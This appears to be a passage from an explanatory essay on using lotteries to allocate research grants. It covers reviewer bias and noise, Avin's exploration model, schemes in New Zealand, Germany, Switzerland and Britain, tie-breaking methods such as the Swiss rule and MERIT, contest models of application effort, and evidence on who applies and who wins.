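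The success of the highest-score rule is weak evidence for golden tickets, because papers with one very good review tend to have good averages too. Once Wang adjusted for the average, the advantage disappeared. Another comparison used 698 pairs of papers with identical averages, where one paper in each pair had a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept and the other didn't. The difference in citations was only 0.2 percentile points.

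This is good evidence that reviewers' average scores contain information, even among papers they rejected. It also counts against treating one reviewer's enthusiasm as a sign of hidden quality. But the advantage is modest. Individual papers varied with a standard deviation of about 26 percentile points, so many papers with poor averages did better than papers with good ones. The result also doesn't count against drawing lots among strong candidates, because Wang's lottery included the worst rejected papers along with the near misses.

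### What citations and conference papers can't show

Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. Under three assumptions about these papers, panel means still beat the lottery by between 5.1 and 9.9 points, and minority support still did about as well as chance. The results could change more than that if these papers were unusual. Also, no reviewer used a golden ticket. Reviewers with only one ticket might choose more carefully, or know something not reflected in their score.

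A more serious limitation is that average citation percentiles barely reflect breakthroughs. If a rule selects 100 papers and one rises from the 50th percentile to the 99th, the average goes up by about half a point, which is far too little for this study to detect. A paper that transforms a field also gets almost the same percentile as one that is merely very popular. Gillies's argument for random choice depends on rare successes being worth a hundred or more ordinary projects, and Wang accepts that the study doesn't test such claims.

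Citations may also reflect the same tastes as the reviews. The people who cite a machine-learning paper in its first two years are largely the same people who review for machine-learning conferences. If they all undervalue unfamiliar work, it will get low scores and few early citations, and the scores will seem to have predicted its quality. Rejecting work like Avery's or zur Hausen's could easily look correct after two years.

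Reviewing a paper is probably easier than reviewing a grant proposal. *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review* points out that grant reviewers have to forecast results, while journal reviewers assess finished work. The ICLR scores might therefore make grant reviewers look more perceptive than they are.

The two kinds of review may even favour different projects. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, give the example of an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Suppose 70% of scientists are almost certain there isn't, and 30% are almost certain there is. A result is worth 1 to someone whose mind it changes and 0 to everyone else.

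If grant reviewers care only about what they themselves will learn, all of them value the experiment at 0, because each expects to be proved right. Once someone has done it, though, the result is worth 0.3 on average if Mars is lifeless and 0.7 if it isn't. The same people could turn down the proposal and later be glad to publish the paper. If the reviewers instead ask how much their colleagues will learn, 70% of them value the experiment at 0.3 and 30% at 0.7, which averages

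$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42.$$

So a funder might get more favourable reviews of risky work just by changing the question it asks reviewers. The result is theoretical, and real scientists are rarely so certain, but it shows that reviewers can understand a valuable project and still reject it.

### Blind, noisy or biased?

A simple way to compare these possibilities is to write a reviewer's score for a proposal as

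$$\text{score} = v - b(d) + \varepsilon,$$

where $v$ is the proposal's true value, $b(d)$ is a penalty that depends on its distance $d$ from past work, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Noisy reviewers have a large $\varepsilon$, and reviewers who are biased against novelty have a $b(d)$ that grows with distance. Blind reviewers give unfamiliar proposals scores that have nothing to do with $v$. In Avin's model, reviewers have no bias or error within the vision range and are completely blind beyond it.

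Real reviewers are certainly noisy and probably biased against very novel work. Besides the medical school experiment, Wang cites a systematic review of 105 studies in which a bias against innovative work was the clearest effect of grant peer review. Blindness may also exist, but there is little direct evidence of it. Testing for it would mean funding unfamiliar proposals whatever their scores and seeing whether the scores predicted the results.

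In the simulations, Avin's best-visible rule gives an unfamiliar proposal no chance, however good it is. If reviewers only penalised unfamiliarity, an outstanding unfamiliar proposal could still win, though a merely good one would lose to something more conventional. Peer review would then be better at finding distant hills than it is in the model. Avin describes the vision range as a stand-in for bias against novelty.

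If the main problem is noise, a funder can get more reviews, use ranking methods that allow for noise, or draw lots among proposals with similar scores, but it has no reason to give weak proposals the same chance as strong ones.

Adding reviewers can make the effect of a shared bias worse. Suppose an unfamiliar proposal is truly half a point better than a conventional one, but every reviewer takes off a full point for novelty. Suppose individual scores also vary at random with a standard deviation of 1.7, about what Boudreau and colleagues found after allowing for differences between proposals and between reviewers. With one reviewer for each proposal, the better proposal scores higher 42% of the time. With ten reviewers each, it scores higher only 26% of the time, because averaging removes much of the random variation that sometimes offset the novelty penalty.

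A funder could address bias by warning reviewers about it or by adding points for novelty. Adding points requires knowing how large the novelty penalty is, and an estimate from one medical school is a poor basis for that. A draw among the highest-scoring proposals happens too late, after the penalty has removed many of the unfamiliar ones. Reserving money for proposals that reviewers would normally mark down, as the triage rule does, would help with either bias or blindness. But if reviewers are only biased, their scores are still a guide to which unfamiliar proposals are better, so the funder could use them instead of choosing at random.

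## Where do funders let chance decide, and does that test the model?

Some funders have used lotteries for more than a decade, but their results mostly don't test Avin's model. Nearly all of these funders draw lots among proposals that reviewers have already judged and approved, rather than among proposals that reviewers can't judge, as the triage rule does.

Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, classify funding schemes by how much they leave to chance. They know of no funder that has ever run a full lottery, with no review at all. The real schemes are partial lotteries, and most belong to one of three types:

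- In a *tie-breaking lottery*, reviewers rank the proposals, and the funder draws lots only when it can't afford every proposal in a group of equals. Funders in Switzerland, Norway and Ireland have used this type.
- In a *lottery with bypass*, the reviewers' favourites get grants directly, and the funder draws the other winners from the remaining acceptable proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation and the Austrian Science Fund have done this.
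- In a *lottery of fundable proposals*, everything that passes review has the same chance. New Zealand's health research funder and the British Academy work this way, and it is roughly what Fang and Casadevall recommended for the NIH.

### How four funders do it

The Health Research Council of New Zealand started first, launching its Explorer Grants in 2013 to encourage novel ideas, as Avin recounts in *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018). The funder's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) set the maximum grant at NZ$150,000 over two years. Applicants leave out their names and institutions, and reviewers don't score or rank anything. Instead, three committee members each decide whether a project is potentially transformative, whether it is viable, and whether it is likely to advance Māori health. If a majority think it meets all three criteria, it enters the draw. The funder puts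 these projects in random order and offers grants in that order until the money runs out. Its governing Council makes the final decisions and also considers government priorities.

Before the rules changed for 2026, a project entered the draw automatically only if its reviewers were unanimous, and the committee met to discuss some of the others. The funder has now dropped that meeting and lets a majority of reviewers decide. If three reviewers decide independently and each has an even chance of approving a project, it will get unanimous support one time in eight but majority support half the time. The new rule therefore gives projects that divide opinion a better chance of entering the draw, unless the old meetings let most of them in. The scheme's awards this year include seven listed in the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026).

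The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, ran its Experiment! programme from 2013 to 2021. It offered up to €120,000 for risky ideas in science and engineering, and from 2017 it awarded some of the grants by lottery. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* describes the procedure. Staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications in each round. An outside jury, which didn't know who the applicants were, decided which were fundable and picked the best 15 to 20 for funding. The foundation then put all the fundable applications, including the jury's picks, into a drum and drew as many as the jury had picked. The foundation reports that the first lottery round had 594 applications, of which 119 were shortlisted. The jury approved 17 directly, and 85 went into the drum.

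The Volkswagen Foundation returned to lotteries in 2025 with a programme that gives pairs of researchers time for creative thinking. The foundation's *Night Science* reports that 54 pairs applied, 32 passed the review and ten won.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses chance only as a last resort. It tried tie-breaking lotteries between 2018 and 2020 in a fellowship scheme for recent PhD graduates, then extended them to all its schemes, as Research Professional News reported. Panels rank the proposals, and the funder draws a line where the money runs out. If the line falls within a group of equally good proposals, the funder may choose among them by lot. The SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised* dates this option to 2021.

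The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery for its Small Research Grants since 2022. Assessors check the quality and interest of the proposal, the applicant's track record, the methods, the timetable and the costs. Everyone who passes has the same chance of a grant. About 60% of applicants pass, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The latest round at that time had over 1,100 applications, so roughly 660 would have entered the draw. The Academy added a lottery to a smaller scheme in 2024 and has extended the Small Research Grants trial to 2028.

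Two other funders hold the draw before reviewers read a full proposal, as the Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods* explains. Applicants to Villum Experiment in Denmark and Freiraum in Germany (which funds innovation in university teaching) submit a short expression of interest. The funder draws lots to decide who may write a full proposal, and reviewers then choose among those proposals. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) studied the German scheme in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* and estimated that it reduced costs.

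| Scheme | Lottery began | Who enters the draw | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer Grants (New Zealand) | 2013 | Projects that a majority of three reviewers approve | Made awards this year |
| Experiment! (Germany) | 2017 | Everything the jury considers fundable | Ended in 2021 |
| SNSF (Switzerland) | 2018 | Proposals tied at the funding line | An option in all schemes |
| Small Research Grants (Britain) | 2022 | Everything above a quality threshold | Trial runs to 2028 |
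| Freiraum (Germany) | 2023 | Expressions of interest, before review | Runs annually |
| Night Science (Germany) | 2025 | Everything that passes review | Next deadline expected in early 2027 |
| Villum Experiment (Denmark) | Two most recent rounds | Expressions of interest, before review | Continuing to report on its experience |

In September 2026, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, announced eight measures to speed up grant assessment, including limits on the number of applications, larger grants and AI-assisted assessment. None of the eight, which Salmon describes in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026), is a lottery. In the same month, the neuroscientist Adrien Peyrache described an attempt to start a lottery in a small Canadian sleep research programme in The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026).

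### Deciding which proposals are tied

If two proposals have average scores of 4.31 and 4.29, probably no one can tell which is better. A funder that draws lots only among equally good proposals therefore needs a rule for deciding which proposals count as equal. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) presents a rule developed for the SNSF.

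The method starts with a statistical model of the scores. Reviewer $j$ gives proposal $i$ the score

$$y_{ij} = \bar{y} + \theta_i + \lambda_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average score, $\theta_i$ is how much better the proposal is than average, $\lambda_{ij}$ reflects how generous the reviewer tends to be, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. Fitting the model corrects for harsh and generous reviewers. It also gives the probability that any one proposal is better than any other.

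The next step is to calculate each proposal's expected rank,

$$ER_i = 1 + \sum_{k \neq i} \Pr(\theta_i \le \theta_k).$$

Suppose the first of three proposals has a 90% chance of being better than the second and an 80% chance of being better than the third. Its expected rank is $1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3$. An expected rank of exactly 1 would mean the funder was certain that the proposal was the best.

Each proposal also gets a 50% credible interval, a range of ranks that has a 50% chance of containing the true one. If there is money for 30 grants, the provisional funding line goes at the expected rank of the 30th proposal. The funder then treats each proposal in one of three ways:

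1. If the whole interval is better than the line, the proposal gets a grant.
2. If the whole interval is worse than the line, the funder rejects it.
3. If the interval crosses the line, the proposal enters a draw for the remaining grants.

Heyard and colleagues applied this method to five fellowship panels from February 2020, using the proposals that the panels had discussed because they were neither clear winners nor clear failures. Three panels needed no draw. In medicine, the method funded five proposals outright and drew two more from a group of four. In science and engineering, it funded four outright and drew two more from another group of four. So chance would have decided only four of the 32 grants.

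The lottery groups are small partly by design. Heyard and colleagues describe the narrow 50% interval as a political choice, because lotteries are controversial. With 95% intervals, more proposals would have intervals that overlap the funding line and would enter the lottery, so chance would play a larger part even if the reviewers' scores were the same.

### When a threshold draw picks the wrong proposal

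A simpler method is to draw with equal chances from all proposals that reviewers rate above a threshold. But this ignores any differences reviewers see among those proposals. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, point out that it can fund a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly better.

In an invented example, five proposals compete for two grants. The funder estimates each proposal's quality on a scale of 0 to 100, and has a range that it is confident contains the true value.

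| Proposal | Best estimate | Range | Chance in a threshold draw | Chance under the Swiss rule | Chance under the 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75–85 | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| B | 70 | 50–90 | 40% | 33% | 40% |
| C | 65 | 50–80 | 40% | 33% | 40% |
| D | 60 | 40–80 | 40% | 33% | 40% |
| E | 55 | 50–60 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A is better than E even if A is as bad as it could be and E is as good as it could be. But if reviewers consider all five good enough, the funder is equally likely to draw any of the ten possible pairs. Three of those pairs (B and E, C and E, D and E) include E but not A, so there is a 30% chance that the funder supports E and turns down A, which would be hard to explain to A's applicant.

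The Swiss rule avoids the problem here. For simplicity, the table applies it to quality scores, although the SNSF would use ranks. The line goes at 70, the second-highest estimate. A's whole range is above 70, so A gets a grant. E's whole range is below 70, so E gets nothing. B, C and D draw lots for the other grant.

### Choosing the odds

Goldberg and colleagues propose a method called MERIT, which can give proposals different chances of being funded. It uses only a range of values for each proposal, so the funder doesn't have to say how likely any value within the range is. The range might come from the lowest and highest scores that reviewers gave, or from several plausible statistical models. MERIT treats two proposals as indistinguishable if their ranges overlap.

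The method considers every ranking of the proposals that is consistent with the ranges. In the example, A has to rank above E, but B could come first or last. For any set of odds, it finds the ranking under which the funder would do worst, and it chooses the odds that make this worst case as good as possible. With $k$ grants, where $p_i$ is proposal $i$'s chance of winning and $\sigma(i)$ is its true rank, the problem is

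$$\max_{p}\; \min_{\sigma} \sum_{i:\,\sigma(i)\le k} p_i, \qquad \text{with } \sum_i p_i = k.$$

The sum is the expected number of the true top $k$ proposals that win grants.

If each of the five proposals has a 40% chance, the funder will support 0.8 of the two best on average, whichever two those are. No other odds can guarantee more. E could still beat A in the draw, so MERIT's final adjustment moves E's 40% to A. This leaves the guarantee at 0.8 and produces the odds in the last column. A's grant isn't certain, because B, C and D might each be better than A.

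The Swiss rule guarantees only a two-thirds chance of funding one of the best two proposals, since both might be among B, C and D. A funder that picked A and B could miss both, if the best two were C and D. Judging a method by its worst case is cautious, and a funder that trusts its best estimates would have less reason to worry about such cases.

Goldberg and colleagues compared the methods on reviews from the SNSF and two machine-learning conferences. In the worst case, MERIT selected up to 19 percentage points more of the top proposals than the Swiss rule did. When the simulated scores followed the Swiss statistical model, the two did about equally well on average. The two methods also differed little on the 353 Swiss proposals, which competed for 106 grants. The Swiss rule would fund about 99 outright and choose seven by lottery from 13, while MERIT would fund 100 and choose six from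 12.

Under both the Swiss rule and MERIT, funding more grants can lower some proposals' chances. In the Swiss data, increasing the number of grants from 89 to 90 would reduce some proposals' chances under the Swiss rule from 75% to 52%, presumably because the funding line moves into a larger group of similar proposals. MERIT also assumes that every grant costs the same, and it is harder to explain to applicants than a single funding line.

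Goldberg and colleagues also prove that a funder with a complete statistical model that it trusts never needs a lottery. A lottery's expected value is an average of the expected values of the selections it might produce, so it can't be higher than that of the best selection. The funder could do at least as well by choosing that selection directly. A lottery therefore needs some other justification, such as doubt about the model, fairness or saving reviewers' time.

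### Breaking ties is not exploring

In Avin's model, these schemes would have little in common with the triage rule. His reviewers know the exact value of every visible project, so two proposals would almost never tie. A tie-breaking lottery would therefore fund almost the same projects as the best-visible rule, which did worse than the model's lottery rule on large landscapes.

A threshold draw would choose at random among visible projects that were good enough. This might spread researchers over more hills and reduce the crowding that hurts peer review, but it still wouldn't explore much, because it would never fund a project that reviewers couldn't see.

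Drawing lots before the review wouldn't either. In the funding round described earlier, the funder had ten grants and 50 candidates, 14 of whom it could judge. If it first eliminated half the candidates by lot, about seven of those 14 would remain. Reviewers applying the best-visible rule would fund those seven and leave three grants unspent. An unfamiliar idea would have the same chance as any other of reaching the reviewers, but it would still have to persuade them.

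Feliciani and colleagues simulated review panels that made errors and had biases. Tie-breaking lotteries behaved much like ordinary peer review, while the results of lotteries with bypass depended heavily on how many grants the funder awarded by lot. Their model has no landscape, so it can't show whether any of these schemes helps a field find new topics.

A successful tie-breaking lottery would therefore do little to test Avin's main claim. It might show that reviewers waste time on distinctions they can't make reliably, which is a good reason to draw lots, but not that the proposals they reject or can't assess are worth funding.

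The foundation compared the Experiment! projects its jury chose with those it drew by lottery. Knoke reports that about 60% of each group produced publications and that the groups had similar numbers of patent applications. *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), by DORA, which campaigns to improve research assessment, adds that the two sets of grants had similar effects on careers and later funding.

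This result is encouraging for lotteries but doesn't quite fit Avin's model. The jury had read all these proposals and judged them fundable, so in the model's terms they were visible. Reviewers who knew the proposals' exact values should have picked better projects than a random draw, at least judged by their value at the time. A more natural explanation is that the jury's rankings were noisy, as research on reviewer disagreement would suggest.

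The comparison is also fairly weak. The jury chose 15 to 20 projects per round, and even with 80 projects in each group, the difference between two publication rates of about 60% would have a margin of error of 15 percentage points. Some of the projects drawn by lot may also have been the jury's favourites, since those were included in the draw. The publication rate counts projects that led to any publication, so it doesn't measure how many led to a breakthrough.

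The Explorer Grants come closest to what Avin had in mind. The reviewer guidelines state that transformative research "may be challenging to accept" and is likely to lack supporting data, and they exclude projects that are merely the next step in existing work. Reviewers don't have to predict which project will succeed, but at least two of the three have to agree that a project is viable, which is hard to confirm if they can't assess it. The scheme probably funds ideas that reviewers find surprising but can understand.

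The British Academy's threshold is further from the triage rule because it includes the applicant's track record, which works against newcomers. About 40% of applications fail. Some of these must be weak, but others may only have been hard to judge, and a pass or fail result doesn't separate the two.

### A trial that would test the model

To test the triage rule, a funder would have to ask reviewers a question that these schemes leave out, namely whether they feel able to judge the proposal at all. A trial could work like this:

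1. Staff remove applications that are fraudulent, unsafe or plainly incompetent. Reviewers score the rest and mark any that they can't judge. The funder also measures how far each proposal is from past projects, in case reviewers are overconfident.
2. The funder assigns research topics at random to one of three policies and keeps to it for at least ten years. Under the first policy, reviewers choose all the projects. Under the second, they choose half, and the funder draws the other half from proposals they approved. Under the third, it draws that half from proposals they couldn't judge.
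3. Researchers follow both funded and rejected applicants. Experts who don't know how the funder chose each project then rate what each topic has contributed, including its few best results.

Randomising whole topics is important because the benefits in Avin's model don't all go to the grant holder, and comparing individual grants would miss the rest. An explorer may reveal a hill that other researchers climb, or leave more room on a crowded one.

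If Avin is right, topics under the policy that funds proposals reviewers can't judge should eventually contribute the most. If the two lottery policies do equally well and both beat peer review, the benefit probably comes from spreading money more widely rather than from reaching unfamiliar work. If funding the proposals reviewers can't judge does worst, their reluctance to support work they don't understand will look sensible.

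Such a test is difficult because breakthroughs are rare. If 1% of ordinary grants and 2% of exploratory grants led to one, even a simple comparison of individual grants would need about 2,300 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Experiment! made 183 grants in total. At €120,000 each, the grants needed would cost around €550 million, and randomising by topic would require even more of them.

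A funder could start with the cheaper test mentioned earlier, which checks whether reviewers' scores for unfamiliar proposals predict the results. Reviewers would score proposals they said they couldn't judge, and the funder would ignore those scores and choose 200 of the proposals by lot. That would give researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as low as 0.2 between scores and results.

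The British Academy could cheaply estimate how much luck affects which proposals get into its lottery. It lets applicants who passed the threshold but lost the draw resubmit the same proposal once, and warns in its *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027* that they might not pass again. The Academy could count how many unchanged proposals fail the second time.

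## Do lotteries save effort or change what researchers propose?

In Avin's simulations, applying for a grant takes no time, and researchers propose the same projects whichever rule the funder uses. Neither is true of real funding. A lottery might let researchers spend less time on applications or encourage them to propose stranger ideas, but it might also attract applicants with weak projects who would not otherwise have applied.

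### What applications cost

Some of the best figures on the effort of applying come from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. Avin describes a survey of 285 of its applicants in 2012, when a new proposal took 38 days on average and ran to 80–120 pages. Applicants spent an estimated 550 working years on that round, and 79% of the proposals failed. At the applicants' salaries, the time was worth 14% of the funding budget.

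Reviewing proposals costs much less than preparing them. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites an Australian estimate that applicants bear 85% of the total cost, reviewers 10% and administrators 5%. If the same split held in 2012, the whole process cost about a sixth of the budget. A funder could save all of that only by holding a lottery that required no proposals.

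In small schemes with many applicants, the time spent applying can be worth more than the money on offer. Schweiger and colleagues mention a private computer science call that had $120,000 to give away and funded two of 1,090 applications. If each application took more than $110 worth of someone's time, the applicants' combined time was worth more than the grants.

### The contest model

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, model how much effort applicants would choose to put in. They use the economic theory of contests, in which competitors can't recover their effort if they lose.

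Each researcher has a project of scientific value $v$ and decides how strong a proposal to write. A proposal of strength $x$ costs $c(v,x)$, measured as the science the researcher could have done in that time. Stronger proposals cost more, but a good idea is easier to write up well than a poor one. Writing also sharpens the idea, so the researcher gets back a share $k$ of the cost. The researcher chooses the $x$ that maximises

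$$(v + v_0)\,\eta(x) - (1-k)\,c(v,x),$$

where $\eta(x)$ is the chance of funding and $v_0$ is any private benefit of winning, such as promotion. The funder wants as much science as possible from its grants after subtracting the science lost to writing, $(1-k)\,c$.

In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, project values run from 0.25 to 1, with poor ideas common and excellent ones rare. The cost is $x^2/v$, researchers get back a third of it, and $v_0$ is zero. In the simplest case, reviewers never make mistakes. Everyone with a project above some cutoff value $v^*$ then wins, and they all write to the same standard, which is just high enough that a researcher at the cutoff gains nothing by applying. That researcher gives up science worth $v^*$ to win a grant worth $v^*$. A researcher with a better project gives up less science to reach the same standard, an amount worth $v^{*2}/v$.

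| Share of applicants funded | Average value of a funded project | Science lost per grant | Net gain per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

As the funder becomes more selective, it funds better projects, but the losses from competition grow faster than the quality of the projects. Private rewards increase these losses. With a private reward of $v_0 = 0.25$, the loss at a 15% success rate rises to 0.85 per grant, which is more than the value of the science funded.

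Reviewers' mistakes reduce the waste. Researchers have less reason to polish a proposal if reviewers can't reliably tell that it is better, so a competition with imperfect reviewers can do some good even when it funds only one project.

Now suppose a funder that can afford 15% of the proposals enters the best 45% in a draw. The standard for entry is lower, and meeting it brings only a one-in-three chance of a grant, so a researcher with a project worth 0.9 gives up only 0.09, compared with 0.56 in the competition. The average funded project is worse (0.66 instead of 0.81), but the net gain per grant rises from 0.18 to 0.28, exactly what it would be if the funder funded 45% outright. Gross and Bergstrom prove that, in general, the net gain per grant depends on the share of applicants who get into the draw, not on the number of grants.

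The same researcher would still prefer the competition, where the expected net gain is 0.34, to the lottery, where it is 0.21. People with the best projects therefore have a selfish reason to oppose lotteries, even when lotteries would benefit science as a whole.

Gross and Bergstrom didn't take their numbers from data, and the example shouldn't be read too literally. The average project in the whole pool is worth 0.5, so a funder that asked for no proposals and chose people at random would gain 0.5 per grant, more than in any row of the table. This happens because even the worst project is worth a quarter as much as the best, and the model assumes that nobody new applies when applying takes no effort.

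The example also seems to exaggerate the waste. At Australia's 21% success rate, the science lost in the example equals 73% of the value of the grants, whereas the survey valued applicants' time at 14% of the budget, though the two measures aren't quite comparable. Noisy reviewing may explain part of the gap, since the survey suggested that ten more days of work on a proposal would probably raise its chance of success by no more than 2.8%. The prediction that waste grows as success rates fall is more believable than any particular estimate of it.

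### Is the effort useful?

In the contest model, most of the work that goes into a proposal is waste. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) reviews other economic models, some of which lead to the opposite advice.

Lotteries look good when reviewing takes a lot of effort. In a model by Ben-Porath and colleagues, a funder with a single grant can check any applicant's claims, but each check takes effort. Its best policy is to announce a threshold and ask applicants to rate their own projects. If anyone claims to be above the threshold, the funder checks the highest claim and awards that applicant the grant if the claim is true. Otherwise it draws a name without checking anybody. The more effort a check takes, the higher the threshold should be, and the more often the funder should draw lots. Real funders that combine direct awards with a lottery usually review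 every proposal first, which gives up most of this saving.

A lottery also gives people with weak projects more reason to apply. Adda and Ottaviani show that they are more likely to apply when selection is noisier. Suppose an application takes ten days and a grant is worth 100 days to the winner. If a weak project has a 2% chance under careful review, the expected return is two days, less than the application takes, so its author won't apply. Now suppose the funder does only a quick check, which the weak project has an even chance of passing, and funds a quarter of the projects that pass, chosen at random. The expected return rises to 12.5 days, and the author will apply.

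Randomness is also unhelpful when the funder wants applicants to improve their projects. In a model by Augias and Perez-Richet, applicants can put effort into improving their projects before applying. When the funder wants only exceptional projects, its best rule is a fixed quality bar with no lottery, set above the lowest quality it would be willing to fund. The funder then rejects some projects it would like to fund, but with a lower bar, applicants would stop improving their projects sooner.

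A lot depends on whether the weeks spent on a proposal improve the research or only its presentation. Gross and Bergstrom's model represents this with $k$, and their value of a third is a guess. Schweiger and colleagues doubt that reviewers' feedback improves proposals, citing the Australian finding that resubmitted proposals succeeded less often than new ones. That is weak evidence, because every resubmitted proposal had already been rejected once and was probably worse than average.

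### Did applicants spend less time?

If the prize and the odds determine how hard people work, shortening the form shouldn't save much time. Gross and Bergstrom cite the Australian council, which halved the length of its applications in 2014, and researchers then spent more time on them. According to their model, changing the odds with a lottery should save more time.

New Zealand's Explorer Grants offer a rough test. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 325 people who applied between 2013 and 2019, of whom 126 (39%) replied. Only 16% said the lottery had led them to spend less time on their application, while 75% said it made no difference and 5% said they spent more. The median applicant spent ten days on their application.

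This counts against the contest model. About 22% of applications passed the panel, and 65% of those won the draw. At those odds, the calculation above predicts that anyone who would have applied to an ordinary competition should spend 47% less effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that applicants worked just as hard because they still had to persuade a panel. But the survey had no comparison group, and people may not know how long they would have spent otherwise. The model is also meant for long-running schemes whose applicants have learned the odds.

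The survey also asked whether the draw was acceptable. For Explorer Grants, 63% said yes and 25% said no, but for other types of grant 40% said yes and 37% said no. Winners were more likely to accept the draw than people the panel had turned down (78% against 44%) and much more likely to reply (61% against 24%), which inflates the overall figure. The 2019 applicants are a better guide, because they answered before they knew their results and 68% of them replied. Of those 50 respondents, 37 accepted the draw.

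Tie-breaking lotteries are even less likely to save applicants' time, because they decide so few applications. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* examined Swiss fellowship panels in which the draw decided only eight of 134 applications.

A funder can save more by holding the draw before anyone writes a full proposal, as the German teaching scheme Freiraum does. In 2024 it received 6,033 expressions of interest of up to 1,500 characters each. It drew 500 of these by lot, received 461 full proposals and funded 152. Luebber and colleagues estimate that writing, reviewing and administration cost €4.19 million, or 8% of the scheme's budget. They estimate that the cost would have been €13.13 million, or 26%, if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so.

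The larger figure is hypothetical because it relies on applicants' statements about whether they would have submitted a full proposal without the lottery. Response rates were also low, at 16% for the first survey and 18% (82 people) for the one about full proposals. Even so, replacing thousands of full proposals with short ones almost certainly saved time. It might have saved more if the expressions of interest had been quicker to prepare. Applicants and their collaborators reported spending nearly 11 hours on each, and at that rate these took about two-thirds of all the time spent applying.

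### Who applied and who won?

The clearest effect of the British Academy's lottery has been to increase the number of applicants. Before it began in 2022, the Small Research Grants attracted about 600 applications per round. The latest round had over 1,200 for 244 grants, a success rate of 19% according to the British Academy. Unless people now spend half as long on each application, they spend more time in total than before. The Academy also wanted to reduce its assessors' work, but they now have twice as many proposals to check against the quality threshold.

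In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…?*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared applicants to the scheme with applicants to two of the Academy's fellowship programmes, before and after the lottery began. They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the lottery, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond works for the Academy, but the design is better than simply comparing years because it allows for changes that affected all three schemes.

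The mix of winners changed too. The British Academy reported in 2025 that researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applications and from 11% to 17% of awards. Most of the rise in awards came from the change in who applied, since their share would have reached about 16% if they had kept the same relative success as before. Interim figures for all non-white researchers, in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), suggest a larger role for the draw. This group rose from 25% to 35% of applications and from 19% to 34% of awards. Neither set of figures comes with a margin of error.

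Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) funds its top-rated proposals directly and may draw lots among the next tier. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025) compares 605 applications under this system with 605 to the schemes it replaced. NERC limits how many applications each institution may submit, so the total couldn't easily grow. The shares of applicants from ethnic minorities and with declared disabilities rose significantly, but the mix of award winners didn't change significantly.

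White applicants' success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than other applicants' under the old schemes and about nine points higher under the new one. Some of the improvement was luck, since UKRI calculates that a typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points. A draw can't undo bias in the ratings that decide who enters it, and UKRI found that even a draw among all fundable proposals would have done little to close the gaps.

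At Freiraum, women's share of awards rose from 38% in 2022 to 47% in each of the two lottery years. But in 2022 the foundation reviewed only the first 600 proposals to arrive, which probably favoured people who could drop everything else to write, so these figures don't compare a lottery with ordinary peer review.

### Are the ideas any different?

Exploration depends more on what researchers propose than on who applies, and there is hardly any evidence on whether lotteries change proposals. In the New Zealand survey, 25% of respondents said the possibility of a draw had affected how they approached or wrote their application, but that could mean anything from a bolder idea to a different emphasis. One respondent had concentrated on showing that the project was transformative, knowing that nobody would rank it. The British Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, told Times Higher Education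 that the academy's lottery had funded more ideas that "go against the stream", but he gave no measurement.

The Academy could check this by measuring how far proposals are from earlier work in their fields, before and after 2022, and comparing the change with the change in its fellowship schemes. It could also follow the applicants who passed the threshold but lost the draw. Barnett (2025) points out in *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* that a lottery creates a randomised trial of funding. Such a trial shows what difference a grant makes to applicants who passed the threshold, but not whether those who failed it had better ideas.

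### Applications written with AI

ChatGPT appeared within months of the lottery, so generative AI could also explain some of the British Academy's growth, though probably not most of it. Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications for the Academy's postdoctoral fellowships grew by only 14% after ChatGPT's launch, while those for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships grew by 142%. The researchers behind these figures think AI played a significant part but accept that there could be other explanations.

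The same caution applies to the European Research Council's grants for early-career researchers. Applications rose by 60% to 7,710 for the 2027 round, and the projected success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.8%, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60% as Projected Success Rate Falls* (2026). The council had also widened eligibility to people up to ten years past their PhD. Previously, applicants had to be two to seven years past it.

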